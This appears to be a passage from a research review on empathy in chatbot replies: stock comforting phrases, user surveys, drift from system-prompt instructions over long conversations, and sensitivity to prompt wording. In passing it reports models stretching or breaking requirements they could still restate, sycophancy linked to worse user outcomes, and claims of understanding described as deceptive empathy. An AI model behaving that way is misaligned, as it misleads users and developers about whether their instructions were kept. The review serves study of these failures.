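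The scores exaggerate how alike the ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models. Two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A score of 0.8 is less striking against that baseline than against the 0.11 or so typical of answers to unrelated requests. The lowest averages between models are about what two different ideas would score.

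Some excess similarity remains. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Each of the other metaphors was much rarer.

Neither study compares the models' answers with people's. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The same could be true of "I'm so sorry for your loss". Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but dropped the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

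The template study compared empathic replies from models and people, and found that models from different companies resembled each other more than they resembled people. This points to causes that companies share, such as human text, raters' tastes and training on other models' output. For example, ChatGPT wrote the support conversations in ExTES, so a model trained on them could pick up ChatGPT's habits. Differences between companies may also matter, since Qwen's fit to the template fell far more than Llama's between the two studies.

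### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could take a model whose developer has released a copy from each stage of training, and give every copy the same few hundred messages from people in distress. They would generate 50 replies per message at a temperature of 1, without discarding any tokens. They would also ask at least 50 people to answer the same messages, under supervision to make sure they don't use AI. They would then count the stock lines and tactics at each stage.

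To test whether cautious guidelines for raters lead to stock phrases, researchers would have to repeat the preference training with two groups of raters and give only one group the cautious guidelines. They could also compare replies to messages that mention danger with replies to harmless ones, since caution should have more effect where there is more risk.

| Cause | What the experiment would find if the cause were important |
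|---|---|
| Likely text | The earliest copy already uses stock lines about as often as people do, and later training adds little |
| Raters favour familiar text | Preference training makes the commonest lines commoner and keeps equally good lines in the same order |
| Raters like particular lines | Preference training changes the order, so that some previously rare lines become common |
| Bias towards certain strategies | Stock lines become much rarer when the prompt tells the model which strategy to use |
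| Cautious guidelines | Stock sympathy and referrals are more common after training by the raters with cautious instructions |
| Training on other models' text | Stock lines increase after training on conversations written by a model, but not on ones written by people |

In the earlier example, the first line was 1.67 times as likely as the second before training and 2.78 times as likely afterwards, which is 1.67 squared. If a preference for familiar text is the main cause, the formula predicts that training will raise the ratio to the same power for every pair of equally good lines of similar length. A preference for particular lines would not produce this pattern.

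The earliest copy is the hardest to test because it continues text and doesn't reliably answer messages. Researchers would have to present each message as part of a forum thread or add example replies, and either could change which lines the copy uses. Giving the later copies the same thread or examples would keep the comparison fair, but their replies would then be less like those that chatbot users see.

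## Do people mind the stock lines?

People who read a single reply rarely seem to mind its stock lines. Complaints about repetition are common among people who use chatbots for support over months, although most of these users still find the chatbots helpful. Both kinds of evidence are indirect, because ratings of single replies can't measure repetition across replies, and the main survey of users covered generic and repetitive replies in one question.

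### Ratings of single replies

The best-known evidence that people like this style comes from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 195 medical questions that physicians had answered on Reddit. Health professionals compared the two answers to each question without knowing who had written them, with three evaluating each question. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated its empathy 3.65 out of 5, against 2.15 for the physicians. All five evaluators also co-authored the paper.

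One of ChatGPT's answers twice reassures someone who had swallowed a toothpick that it was highly unlikely to cause "any serious harm", once near the beginning and again in the last sentence. The answer also includes "It's natural to be concerned" and "It's understandable that you may be feeling paranoid". All three evaluators preferred it to the physician's shorter, more matter-of-fact answer, and they scored it 4.33 for empathy, against 2.00 for the physician's.

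Each evaluator read about 117 of ChatGPT's answers on average, so they had many chances to notice recurring phrases. Any irritation the phrases caused did not erase ChatGPT's lead. But the published averages combine early and late evaluations, so they don't show whether scores fell as the phrases became familiar.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed 65 of the same questions and their answers to 1,454 people in the United States. Each person read one question and one answer, and imagined having asked the question. The researchers told some people that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, and chose at random whether that attribution was true. The table gives the average empathy ratings out of 5.

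| Real author | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it | Readers believed a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

ChatGPT's text scored about a point higher, whoever people thought had written it. Believing that a physician had written the text added a quarter to a third of a point, whoever the real author was. In a separate comparison that ignored the labels, ChatGPT's lead was 0.65 points (a standardized difference of d = 0.56). That doesn't quite fit the table, whose averages give a lead of at least 0.72 however they are weighted, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

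Ruben and colleagues also had eleven students score the answers for 13 features without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation (d = 0.79), praise for seeking help (0.66) and reassurance (0.44), all of which stock lines usually supply. But ChatGPT's lead was larger for active listening that responded to the patient's own situation (1.57), and the largest difference was that the physicians' answers seemed more rushed (1.82).

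The researchers then grouped features that tended to occur together and checked which groups predicted the empathy ratings. For ChatGPT's answers, four groups explained 22% of the variation in ratings between answers, where about 6% would be expected by chance with so few answers. Two of the groups predicted higher ratings. One was unhurried, collaborative language, and the other combined validation, reassurance and praise with active listening. Because the second group mixes stock lines with attention to the particular patient, the analysis can't show whether readers liked the lines themselves. For the physicians' answers, three groups explained 62% of the variation, so the features that made a physician seem empathic were much easier to identify.

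Newer models also do well on this kind of material. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, raters agreed that Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to health questions from Reddit were empathetic in more than 90% of their ratings. GPT-5 was below 90%, but physicians' answers received more negative ratings than either model's.

### When a stock line gives the author away

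People tend to find a reply less empathic if they think an AI wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, advice labelled as a human's scored higher for empathy than advice labelled as an AI's (d = 0.27). Advice labelled as joint work by a human and an AI scored no better than the AI's. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies generally made people feel more heard than human ones. When both kinds of reply carried accurate labels, they made people feel equally heard.

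A stock phrase could have the same effect as an AI label if readers recognise it as typical of a chatbot. Readers can often tell who wrote a reply. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared advice about medicines from physicians and ChatGPT, three evaluators correctly identified the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 judgments. Those answers were more than twice as long as the physicians', so their length, rather than their phrasing, may have revealed the author. Researchers could test whether phrasing matters by removing stock lines from AI replies and asking readers who wrote each reply and how empathic it is.

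### The case for uniform replies

An advantage of uniform replies is that few are bad. *Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) collected 3,652 replies to six abusive comments of the kind people receive on social media. The replies came from 604 members of the public imagining they were advising a friend, 216 mental health professionals imagining they were advising a patient, and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Pixtral 12B).

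GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 7 on how well they validated the person's feelings, among other qualities. The models' replies averaged 5.92 (SD 0.35), and the professionals' averaged 2.44 (SD 1.47). Because GPT-4o was rating some of its own replies, Bergner and colleagues also asked 431 people to imagine receiving one of the comments and then read three replies, one each from GPT-4o, a professional and a member of the public.

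Participants felt more heard after GPT-4o's reply (5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7) than after the professional's (4.15) or the public's (4.39). Their ratings of GPT-4o also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.28 against about 1.8 for each human group. Overall, 68% preferred the model's reply, and 81% did for the most severe comments. Results were similar among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment.

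Bergner and colleagues consider this consistency a strength of the models, and it is one for someone who needs help once. It protected participants from a cold or careless answer, but each of them read only one reply from GPT-4o, so they had no chance to find the replies monotonous. The preference also doesn't show that participants liked stock phrases, because the models suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping per reply, against 1.3 in the human replies, and participants often gave the practical suggestions as a reason for their choice.

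### Replies about people's own troubles

The raters in these experiments mostly judged replies to someone else's problem, or to one they had imagined. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four experiments in which people chose between a reply from a human and one from an AI. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in all but the third experiment, which took them from earlier research. People chose the human 57–62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies as more empathic when they chose them.

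The second experiment also gives some evidence about repetition. Each of the 196 students read replies to 20 imagined misfortunes, about eight of them, on average, from GPT-4o. On a seven-point scale, the students rated GPT-4o's replies 0.83 points higher for empathy than the human ones, and they thought more effort had gone into them. So reading about eight replies in one sitting, all following the same two instructions, did not eliminate the model's advantage. As with Ayers and colleagues' evaluators, the averages don't show whether the eighth reply pleased people less than the first.

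In the fourth experiment, people described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them. The model's lead shrank to 0.26 points, perhaps because real troubles are harder to answer with a general formula. But the human writers were also different, so the two experiments can't be compared directly. Each person received at most one reply from the model.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute live conversation with one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next, and the combined results cover 944 people.

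People who had asked for an AI and got one rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a human. People who had wanted a human but got an AI did not find it significantly more empathic than a human partner. Another model, used as a judge, rated the AI's replies equally empathic in both cases. So people who wanted an AI liked replies of similar quality more than people who did not, and the same may be true of stock lines. If so, studies that recruit people who already like chatbots would underestimate how many people dislike stock lines.

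### What happens over several weeks

No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of repeated comforting lines on the person who receives them. The closest is a four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half government policy.

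After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by slightly more. So the warm versions became only a little less engaging, and about half of the change in the gap came from people finding the cold versions more engaging.

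Other ratings also suggest that people value comfort less over time. Emotional conversations were more engaging than political ones at first but lost that advantage over the month, and their helpfulness ratings fell even faster. Participants' sense that the model understood them dropped by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones.

Repeated sympathy could produce this pattern, but the warm versions also joked, claimed to have had experiences and disclosed more about themselves over time, and any of these might become tiresome. People may also run out of things to say about a problem after several weeks. The model's forgetting of earlier conversations is a less likely cause, because giving it access to them did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

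Two other studies found that people warmed to AI support over time. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people rated an AI agent's empathy about 35% higher at the end of the study than at the start. The rise was largest for ChatGPT, whose ratings had started lowest, so some people may have begun with low expectations. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. When the conversations were personal, people became more willing to discuss personal matters with an AI and less willing to discuss them with other people.

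A month of daily replies therefore doesn't seem to put most people off. But continued use is weak evidence that people don't mind the stock lines, because people can want more of something they enjoy less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants felt sadder each week when conversations ended, even as they felt less understood.

Researchers could test the effect of repetition by giving people in distress one of two versions of the same chatbot for a month. Both would give the same advice, with equal warmth and at equal length, but one would reuse a handful of comforting sentences and the other would reword them each time. If people came to feel less understood by the first version than by the second, the repeated wording would be the cause. A third version that also varied the order of tactics would show whether people notice the template too.

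### What users complain about

The most direct evidence of what users think comes from a 2026 survey. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults in the United States who had recently had mental health problems and had used an AI chatbot for support in the past year. Of these, 81.2% had received generic or repetitive replies at least occasionally, and 64% of that group, or about half of the whole sample, thought an AI should not reply that way.

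People who met such replies more often also reported more negative outcomes after their conversations. The correlation, adjusted for distress and how often people used AI, was 0.37, close to the 0.39 for sycophancy. Varadarajan and colleagues argue that generic replies therefore look more like a safety problem than a minor annoyance. The survey can't establish that, because someone having a bad time may notice unhelpful replies more or remember them better. It also didn't distinguish between models, so it can't show whether newer ones draw fewer complaints.

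One participant complained that the chatbot "gives the same answers as previous" instead of picking up where the last conversation ended. Another felt worse when ChatGPT did not retain what they had told it. Both complaints are about continuity more than wording, so rephrasing the same answer each time might not satisfy either person.

Yet 74.8% of participants often or very often found their conversations helpful or a relief. Most also approved of warmth from a chatbot, and those who experienced more of it reported better outcomes. So people who object to generic replies don't necessarily want colder ones. When participants rated the importance of seven qualities in a supportive chatbot, honesty about its limits ranked first and emotional warmth last, though warmth still averaged 3.99 out of 5.

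Office workers who rated their own conversations were also mostly satisfied. The user's average rating for empathy was good or very good in 90% of the 672 conversations that Suh and colleagues released. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, the same three that Zhan and colleagues found repeating their tactics. Most users evidently tolerated the repetition or did not notice it, at least in conversations of about ten turns.

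One exception shows how a polite formula can fail. A worker worried about several projects received seven productivity tips and replied that this was overwhelming. The model apologized and then listed three more tips. The worker called the empathy "superficial" and said that such an answer from a person would have felt invalidating.

Smaller studies report similar complaints. In *Artificial Empathy* (2025), some participants called AI replies monotonous, generic or repetitive, while others valued the quick, non-judgmental help. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), several participants sensed that the chatbot was following a script, and one said it felt "not human". The chatbot led people through a structured exercise, so its designers intended some of the predictability.

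The complaint is also older than language models. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) cites a review in which users of earlier mental health chatbots, most of which ran on fixed scripts, often found them repetitive and lacking in empathy. But many of the Reddit users in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) were grateful for ChatGPT's validation, which people in distress often found hard to get elsewhere.

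OpenAI accepted part of the criticism when it promised fewer stock lines in its March 2026 update to ChatGPT. Removing stock phrases addresses complaints about wording, but it would not help the survey participant who kept getting the same answers.

### Whether a predictable reply is a fault

Human helpers learn set phrases too, and some researchers want them to learn more. Ruben and colleagues suggest teaching medical students lines like those in ChatGPT's answers, such as "You've done the right thing by seeking care". Mark Dredze, one of Ayers's co-authors, also proposed using the technology to train doctors in communication, in UC San Diego's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. If a phrase a doctor learned in training can comfort a patient, it is hard to call the same phrase a fault in a chatbot just because it is predictable.

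Stock phrases from doctors and chatbots differ mainly in how often one person hears them. A doctor may say the same sentence to twenty patients in a day, but each patient hears it once, while someone who talks to a chatbot every evening hears it repeatedly. The phrases may also lose their effect as more chatbots and doctors use them. Ruben and colleagues suggest that people may have rated ChatGPT's answers highly because physicians so seldom write such things.

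Sometimes people want a standard reply. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible responses to someone who says they are thinking about suicide. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. A predictable answer is clearly useful here because an improvised one could leave out a helpline number. However, people with recent suicidal thoughts, who are among those the standard reply is meant for, preferred such resources less strongly than others did.

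People's approval of a standard line also doesn't show that it works. Participants strongly approved of chatbots suggesting professional or crisis support, but those who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Those whose chatbot more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. These are correlations, and people with friends to turn to may have received that suggestion more often.

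A stock line is most clearly a fault when it replaces an answer to what the person has just said. In the constructed example about the missed call, almost anyone would first say "I'm so sorry about your dad". The person would probably notice if that were left out, but by the fourth reply they probably wouldn't miss "I understand your feelings".

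## How do instruction-following errors spoil an empathic conversation?

A chatbot that supports someone has to follow the developer's instructions in the system prompt and any that the person adds during the conversation, such as "please just listen". The table shows four ways this can go wrong, using the bereaved person from the constructed example.

| Error | Instruction | What the chatbot does |
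|---|---|---|
| An instruction fades | The developer rules out advice unless the person asks for it | It gives none for six messages, then answers the seventh with five tips for sleeping |
| An instruction is over-applied | The developer asks for empathy | The person asks how to word a death notice, and the reply opens with a paragraph on how painful this must be |
| Two instructions conflict | The developer asks it to listen, and also to ask about sleep, appetite and mood | The person says they can't play the voicemail, and it asks about their appetite |
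| The person's request is ignored | "I don't want suggestions. I just need to tell someone." | It suggests writing a letter to the father |

One reply can involve more than one error. If someone asked for no suggestions ten messages ago and now gets some, the model may have stopped following the request as the conversation went on, or it may never have followed it. The only way to tell is to check the earlier replies.

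### How quickly instructions fade

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts and had them talk for eight rounds. One copy might have to reply in French, for example, and the other to sound joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the latest message with a test question, and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, Llama-2-70B-Chat followed its own instruction less and less and gradually took on its partner's, and GPT-3.5 also drifted.

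Later tests use longer conversations and newer models. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models, using instructions about form and style that real users had given to chatbots, such as avoiding pronouns. Between the first turn and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% when models had one instruction to follow and by 38% when they had three from the start.

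When the models received the three instructions one at a time, the fall was 63%. This figure overstates the drift, because the models had one instruction to follow at the first turn and three at the last. But receiving them gradually does seem to hurt, since after the third instruction the models did worse than when they had received all three at the start. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best overall but still lost up to 12% with one instruction and 25% with three.

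There is much less evidence from emotional conversations. One case is the simulated patient that lost its instructions in 2023, but its makers did not report how often this happened. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides a hint that emotional conversations are difficult for models. Researchers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual pattern as a helpful assistant. It moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, and furthest in those about therapy and philosophy. However, the models had no system prompt, so the experiment did not measure lost instructions.

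### Why they fade

To choose the next token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention. Many components, called heads, each assign their own weights, and each head's weights add up to 1. If all tokens got equal weight, a system prompt of 200 tokens would get 20% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 2% in a text of 10,000.

Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one head of Llama-2-7B over 12 conversations. This share fell as the conversation grew, but less smoothly than it would if all tokens had equal weight. It stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

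The researchers present lost attention as a hypothesis, since attention to the prompt and instruction-following could simply decline together. They also tested it by replacing the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scaling down the other weights to match. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Llama-2-70B-Chat then followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on a test of general knowledge. This suggests that more attention can strengthen an instruction, but it doesn't prove that lost attention weakened it. Repeating the system prompt during the conversation also helped, much as reminders seemed to help the simulated patient.

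A model can stop following an instruction that it can still repeat, so "forgetting" is a misleading name for the problem. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with firm requirements, then asked them over several turns to make the plan more novel or add a component. When asked to restate the requirements in a separate copy of each conversation, the models were 97.3% accurate, yet their plans often departed from those requirements. This was not a test of memory, because the brief was still in the text. The plans stayed closer to the brief when the user only typed "Continue", so the number of turns was not the only cause.

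The model's own replies are a second likely cause. They become part of the text it continues, so if the last three replies ended with advice, the next is likely to end that way too. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), models navigating a maze imitated their earlier moves even when those moves were poor. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 150 real conversations for similar effects and judged that earlier replies had misled the model in about 14% of turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that leaving a model's past replies out of the prompt recovers much of the accuracy it loses in conversation.

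Zhan and colleagues found that a model was much more likely to use a tactic if it had just used it, which was hardly true of people. This is the best evidence for empathic replies, but it is a correlation. A direct test would delete "I understand your feelings" from the conversation so far and count how often the model still used the phrase.

One result from Canaverde and colleagues fits both causes. When a new instruction replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its starting level, even at turn 41, so a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following an instruction it has just received. Accuracy then often fell faster than the first time, perhaps because the text now contained dozens of replies written under other instructions.

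*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models eventually returned to their default way of responding. Most models give advice by default, so an instruction not to is probably one of the harder ones for them to keep following.

### When the story comes out in pieces

People seldom put everything that matters into their first message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how well models cope with this by splitting 600 instructions for tasks such as coding and maths into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one task, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

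Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces over several messages. When the researchers put the same pieces into one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so little information had been lost in the splitting. Scores for GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models tested, fell about as much as those for the small models.

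Most of the loss in performance came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared the good runs with the bad ones. The good runs scored 16% lower than with complete instructions, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models often gave a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on that answer after later messages contradicted it. They also neglected the middle of the conversation, and their long replies introduced more assumptions. When the user repeated all the earlier details at every turn, GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 with complete instructions.

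A chatbot could go wrong with grief in the same way. Told only that someone's father has died, it might assume a long illness, talk about relief, and keep to that theme after the person mentions the missed call. But the 39% figure can't be applied to comforting people, because it comes from tasks with right answers that depend on every piece of the instructions. On a translation task, where the model could handle each new piece separately, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed no such loss. Emotional conversations probably fall between these cases, since the latest message is often enough for an acceptable reply, but a good reply also depends on the earlier messages.

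Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, applied the idea to people seeking support. They split about 470 Reddit posts into pieces and sent the pieces one at a time to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, over more than 6,200 turns. Another model labelled the support strategies in each reply. Llama gave advice in 58.9% of its turns, validated in 55.7%, and taught a fact or skill in 10.9%.

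The team also trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, how distressed it represented the person as being. Between the lowest and highest levels of distress, Llama's teaching fell from 35.8% to 8.3% of turns, while its validation rose from 28.4% to 59.4%. OLMo also taught less, but its validation did not rise. Even the two human annotators barely agreed on what counted as validation. Teaching less may also be right for someone very upset, if they haven't asked to be taught.

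In one conversation, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant asked what to do, what to buy and where to find parenting courses. Llama's reply began its list with "Stay calm and focused" and ended by telling him he would be an amazing dad. When the team sent the whole post at once, the reply included parenting courses and financial planning.

Star and colleagues describe this as praise progressively displacing practical help. Their statistics don't show that the shift was progressive, because they compare levels of distress, not early turns with late ones. In this example, the estimated distress was already at the highest level in the first message. The team also fixed every user message in advance, so the boy could not complain and ask again.

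### Instructions applied too rigidly

In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), seven trained peer counsellors wrote and revised system prompts over 18 months. The prompts were based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people re-examine unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors tried them on themselves in 110 sessions, using models from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3. Three licensed psychologists also assessed 27 simulated sessions. From their comments, the researchers derived 15 kinds of ethical violation.

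Several of the chatbot's errors came from over-applying instructions. In multiple sessions, it classified completely different thoughts as black-and-white thinking, a standard category in the therapy it was providing. One psychologist said it reduced a client's experience to "generic and rote definitions" and gave "irrelevant template advice". The practitioners also said that its long replies turned sessions into lectures, that it offered solutions without leaving clients room to find their own, and that it failed to take up thoughts a client had disclosed earlier.

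They objected to "I hear you" and "I understand" for a different reason. The researchers call these phrases deceptive empathy, because they suggest a self that understands and a bond that doesn't exist. One counsellor said that good therapists say much the same things, but that it "feels wrong" from an AI. On this view, a chatbot is at fault even when it perfectly follows an instruction to sound understanding, so better instruction-following would not remove the problem. Someone who thinks a program can understand in a limited sense need not agree.

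Iftikhar and colleagues show that these faults persisted despite much careful prompting, but they report no rates, so it is unclear how common the faults are. The simulated sessions also put the chatbot at a disadvantage. The researchers took real transcripts and had the chatbot write the counsellor's next reply, so the clients were responding to a human counsellor and could not correct the chatbot or follow up on anything it said. The models are all from 2024 or earlier.

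The main evidence that instructions conflict comes from the 2023 psychiatrist chatbot, which worked through its checklist of symptoms without offering support. General tests show that long lists of rules are hard to satisfy. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules at once, and with 80 rules no reply obeyed them all. This can happen even if a model rarely breaks any one rule. A model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all 80 in fewer than 2% of its replies. The result is a good reason to keep a system prompt short, but it doesn't show that one rule displaced another.

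### Advice instead of listening, and the reverse

Sound advice can still come too early. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) includes an example in which someone says they have no energy, even for yoga, and the supporter urges them to do yoga. The commentary suggests acknowledging the discouragement first, then asking whether the person wants ideas or just wants the supporter to listen.

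The clearest figures on ignored requests come from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* by Ariel and Laban (2026; Guy Laban, not the Philippe Laban of the snowball problem). They wrote 35 messages from distressed people who wanted only support, some of whom said outright that they just needed to vent, and counted the replies that tried to solve the problem instead. In another 65 messages, a distressed person also faced a practical obstacle, such as a deadline or a rule that blocked the obvious plan. For these, they judged whether the reply would still contain a useful answer without its comforting sentences. The 18 models received each message on its own, with no system prompt.

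| Model | Problem-solving in place of support | Comfort in place of help |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.3% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The newer commercial models seldom made either error. Small differences between their error rates mean little, because a rate of 5.7% is only two replies out of 35, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. A model can also make one error without making the other. DeepSeek-V3 never comforted where it should have helped, but in eight of the 35 cases it solved problems where it should have comforted.

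These low rates and the finding by Notsu and colleagues that three recent models suggested ways to handle an emotion in most of their replies can both be right. Notsu and colleagues counted any suggestion, while Ariel and Laban counted only replies in which problem-solving replaced the support. The two studies also used different messages. Recent models may well give advice by default but leave most of it out when someone clearly wants to vent.

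Ariel and Laban also compared versions of OLMo-2, a small open model, from different stages of training, with AI judges doing most of the scoring. The model offered comfort instead of help in 52.3% of replies both before and after it learned to imitate example answers, but in 13.8% after preference training. So preference training doesn't always push a model towards more sympathy at the expense of substance, regardless of its effect on stock phrases.

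Models give more premature advice in longer conversations. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had GPT-4.1 play seven people who had just learned that a relative had dementia. Each talked to four models, and GPT-5.4 counted the faults in the 28 conversations. Mistral Medium offered solutions too early 4.3 times per conversation, GPT-4.1 once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.7 times each.

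GPT-5.4 also counted false claims of understanding, finding 2.7 per conversation from Mistral Medium, 0.6 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none from the other two models. These two faults were several times as common in Mistral Medium, so the models did not "fail alike" in this respect, as Fonseca and colleagues write. They were alike in their wordiness, since each talked 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the person seeking help. The sample is small, and real caregivers might have interrupted or asked for something else.

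### What the newest models still get wrong

General tests show that recent models still lose track of instructions, though how much varies widely between tests. In Kruthof's experiment, GPT-5.4 did best. When pressed to improve the plan, it stretched or broke a requirement it could restate. This happened in 7.9% of runs when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 42.1% when GPT-5.4 itself was. Llama-3.3-70B was above 90% with either judge. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on technical tasks fell by up to about 30% when the user changed what they wanted.

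Medical conversations are closer to emotional support. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Some of the decline may be because follow-up questions are harder. The scores cover the quality of medical answers, so a model's score could fall without the model becoming less kind.

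The recent models that Ariel and Laban tested make far fewer errors on emotional messages than the small open ones, at least in the first reply. It is unknown how long they would keep following a standing instruction with someone in distress, and none of these tests includes the GPT-6 models. Researchers could find out with little change to the method that Li and colleagues used in 2024. They could tell a model to give no advice unless asked, continue a conversation about a bereavement for 50 turns, and insert the same test message at each turn, such as "I still can't sleep."

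## How much does the wording of the prompt change the empathy?

Even a model that follows an instruction for a whole conversation is unreliable if the quality of its replies depends on how the developer phrased that instruction. The 2024 review by Sorin and colleagues lists sensitivity to prompts among the weaknesses of empathic models but gives no figure for it. The term also covers two effects that a developer would judge very differently.

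### New instructions and reworded ones

If a developer changes "Answer the question" to "Answer the question with empathy", the replies should become warmer, and a model that ignored the change would be hard to use. Changing the prompt again to "Give an empathic answer to the question" asks for the same thing in different words, so the replies should stay much as they were. A model that reacted strongly to this second change would be brittle.

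Some rewordings only roughly preserve a prompt's meaning. "Be supportive" can replace "Reply with empathy" in casual speech, but a model could reasonably respond to it with more practical help. A fair test needs paraphrases that readers agree mean the same thing.

They can then measure the effect of rewording as a gap between averages. They write several paraphrases of one instruction, collect replies to the same messages under each, ask people to rate the replies, and calculate:

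paraphrase gap = highest average rating − lowest average rating

The table gives constructed scores for two models, with 100 replies per wording and ratings from 1 to 5.

| Instruction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "Reply with empathy" | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| "Give an empathic reply" | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| "Show empathy in your reply" | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| "Your reply should be empathic" | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| "Respond empathically" | 4.2 | 3.8 |
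| Average | 4.08 | 3.82 |
| Paraphrase gap | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Model A scores half a point higher than model B on empathy with the first wording and half a point lower with the fourth, so a researcher who tried only one of these wordings could report either model as more empathic.

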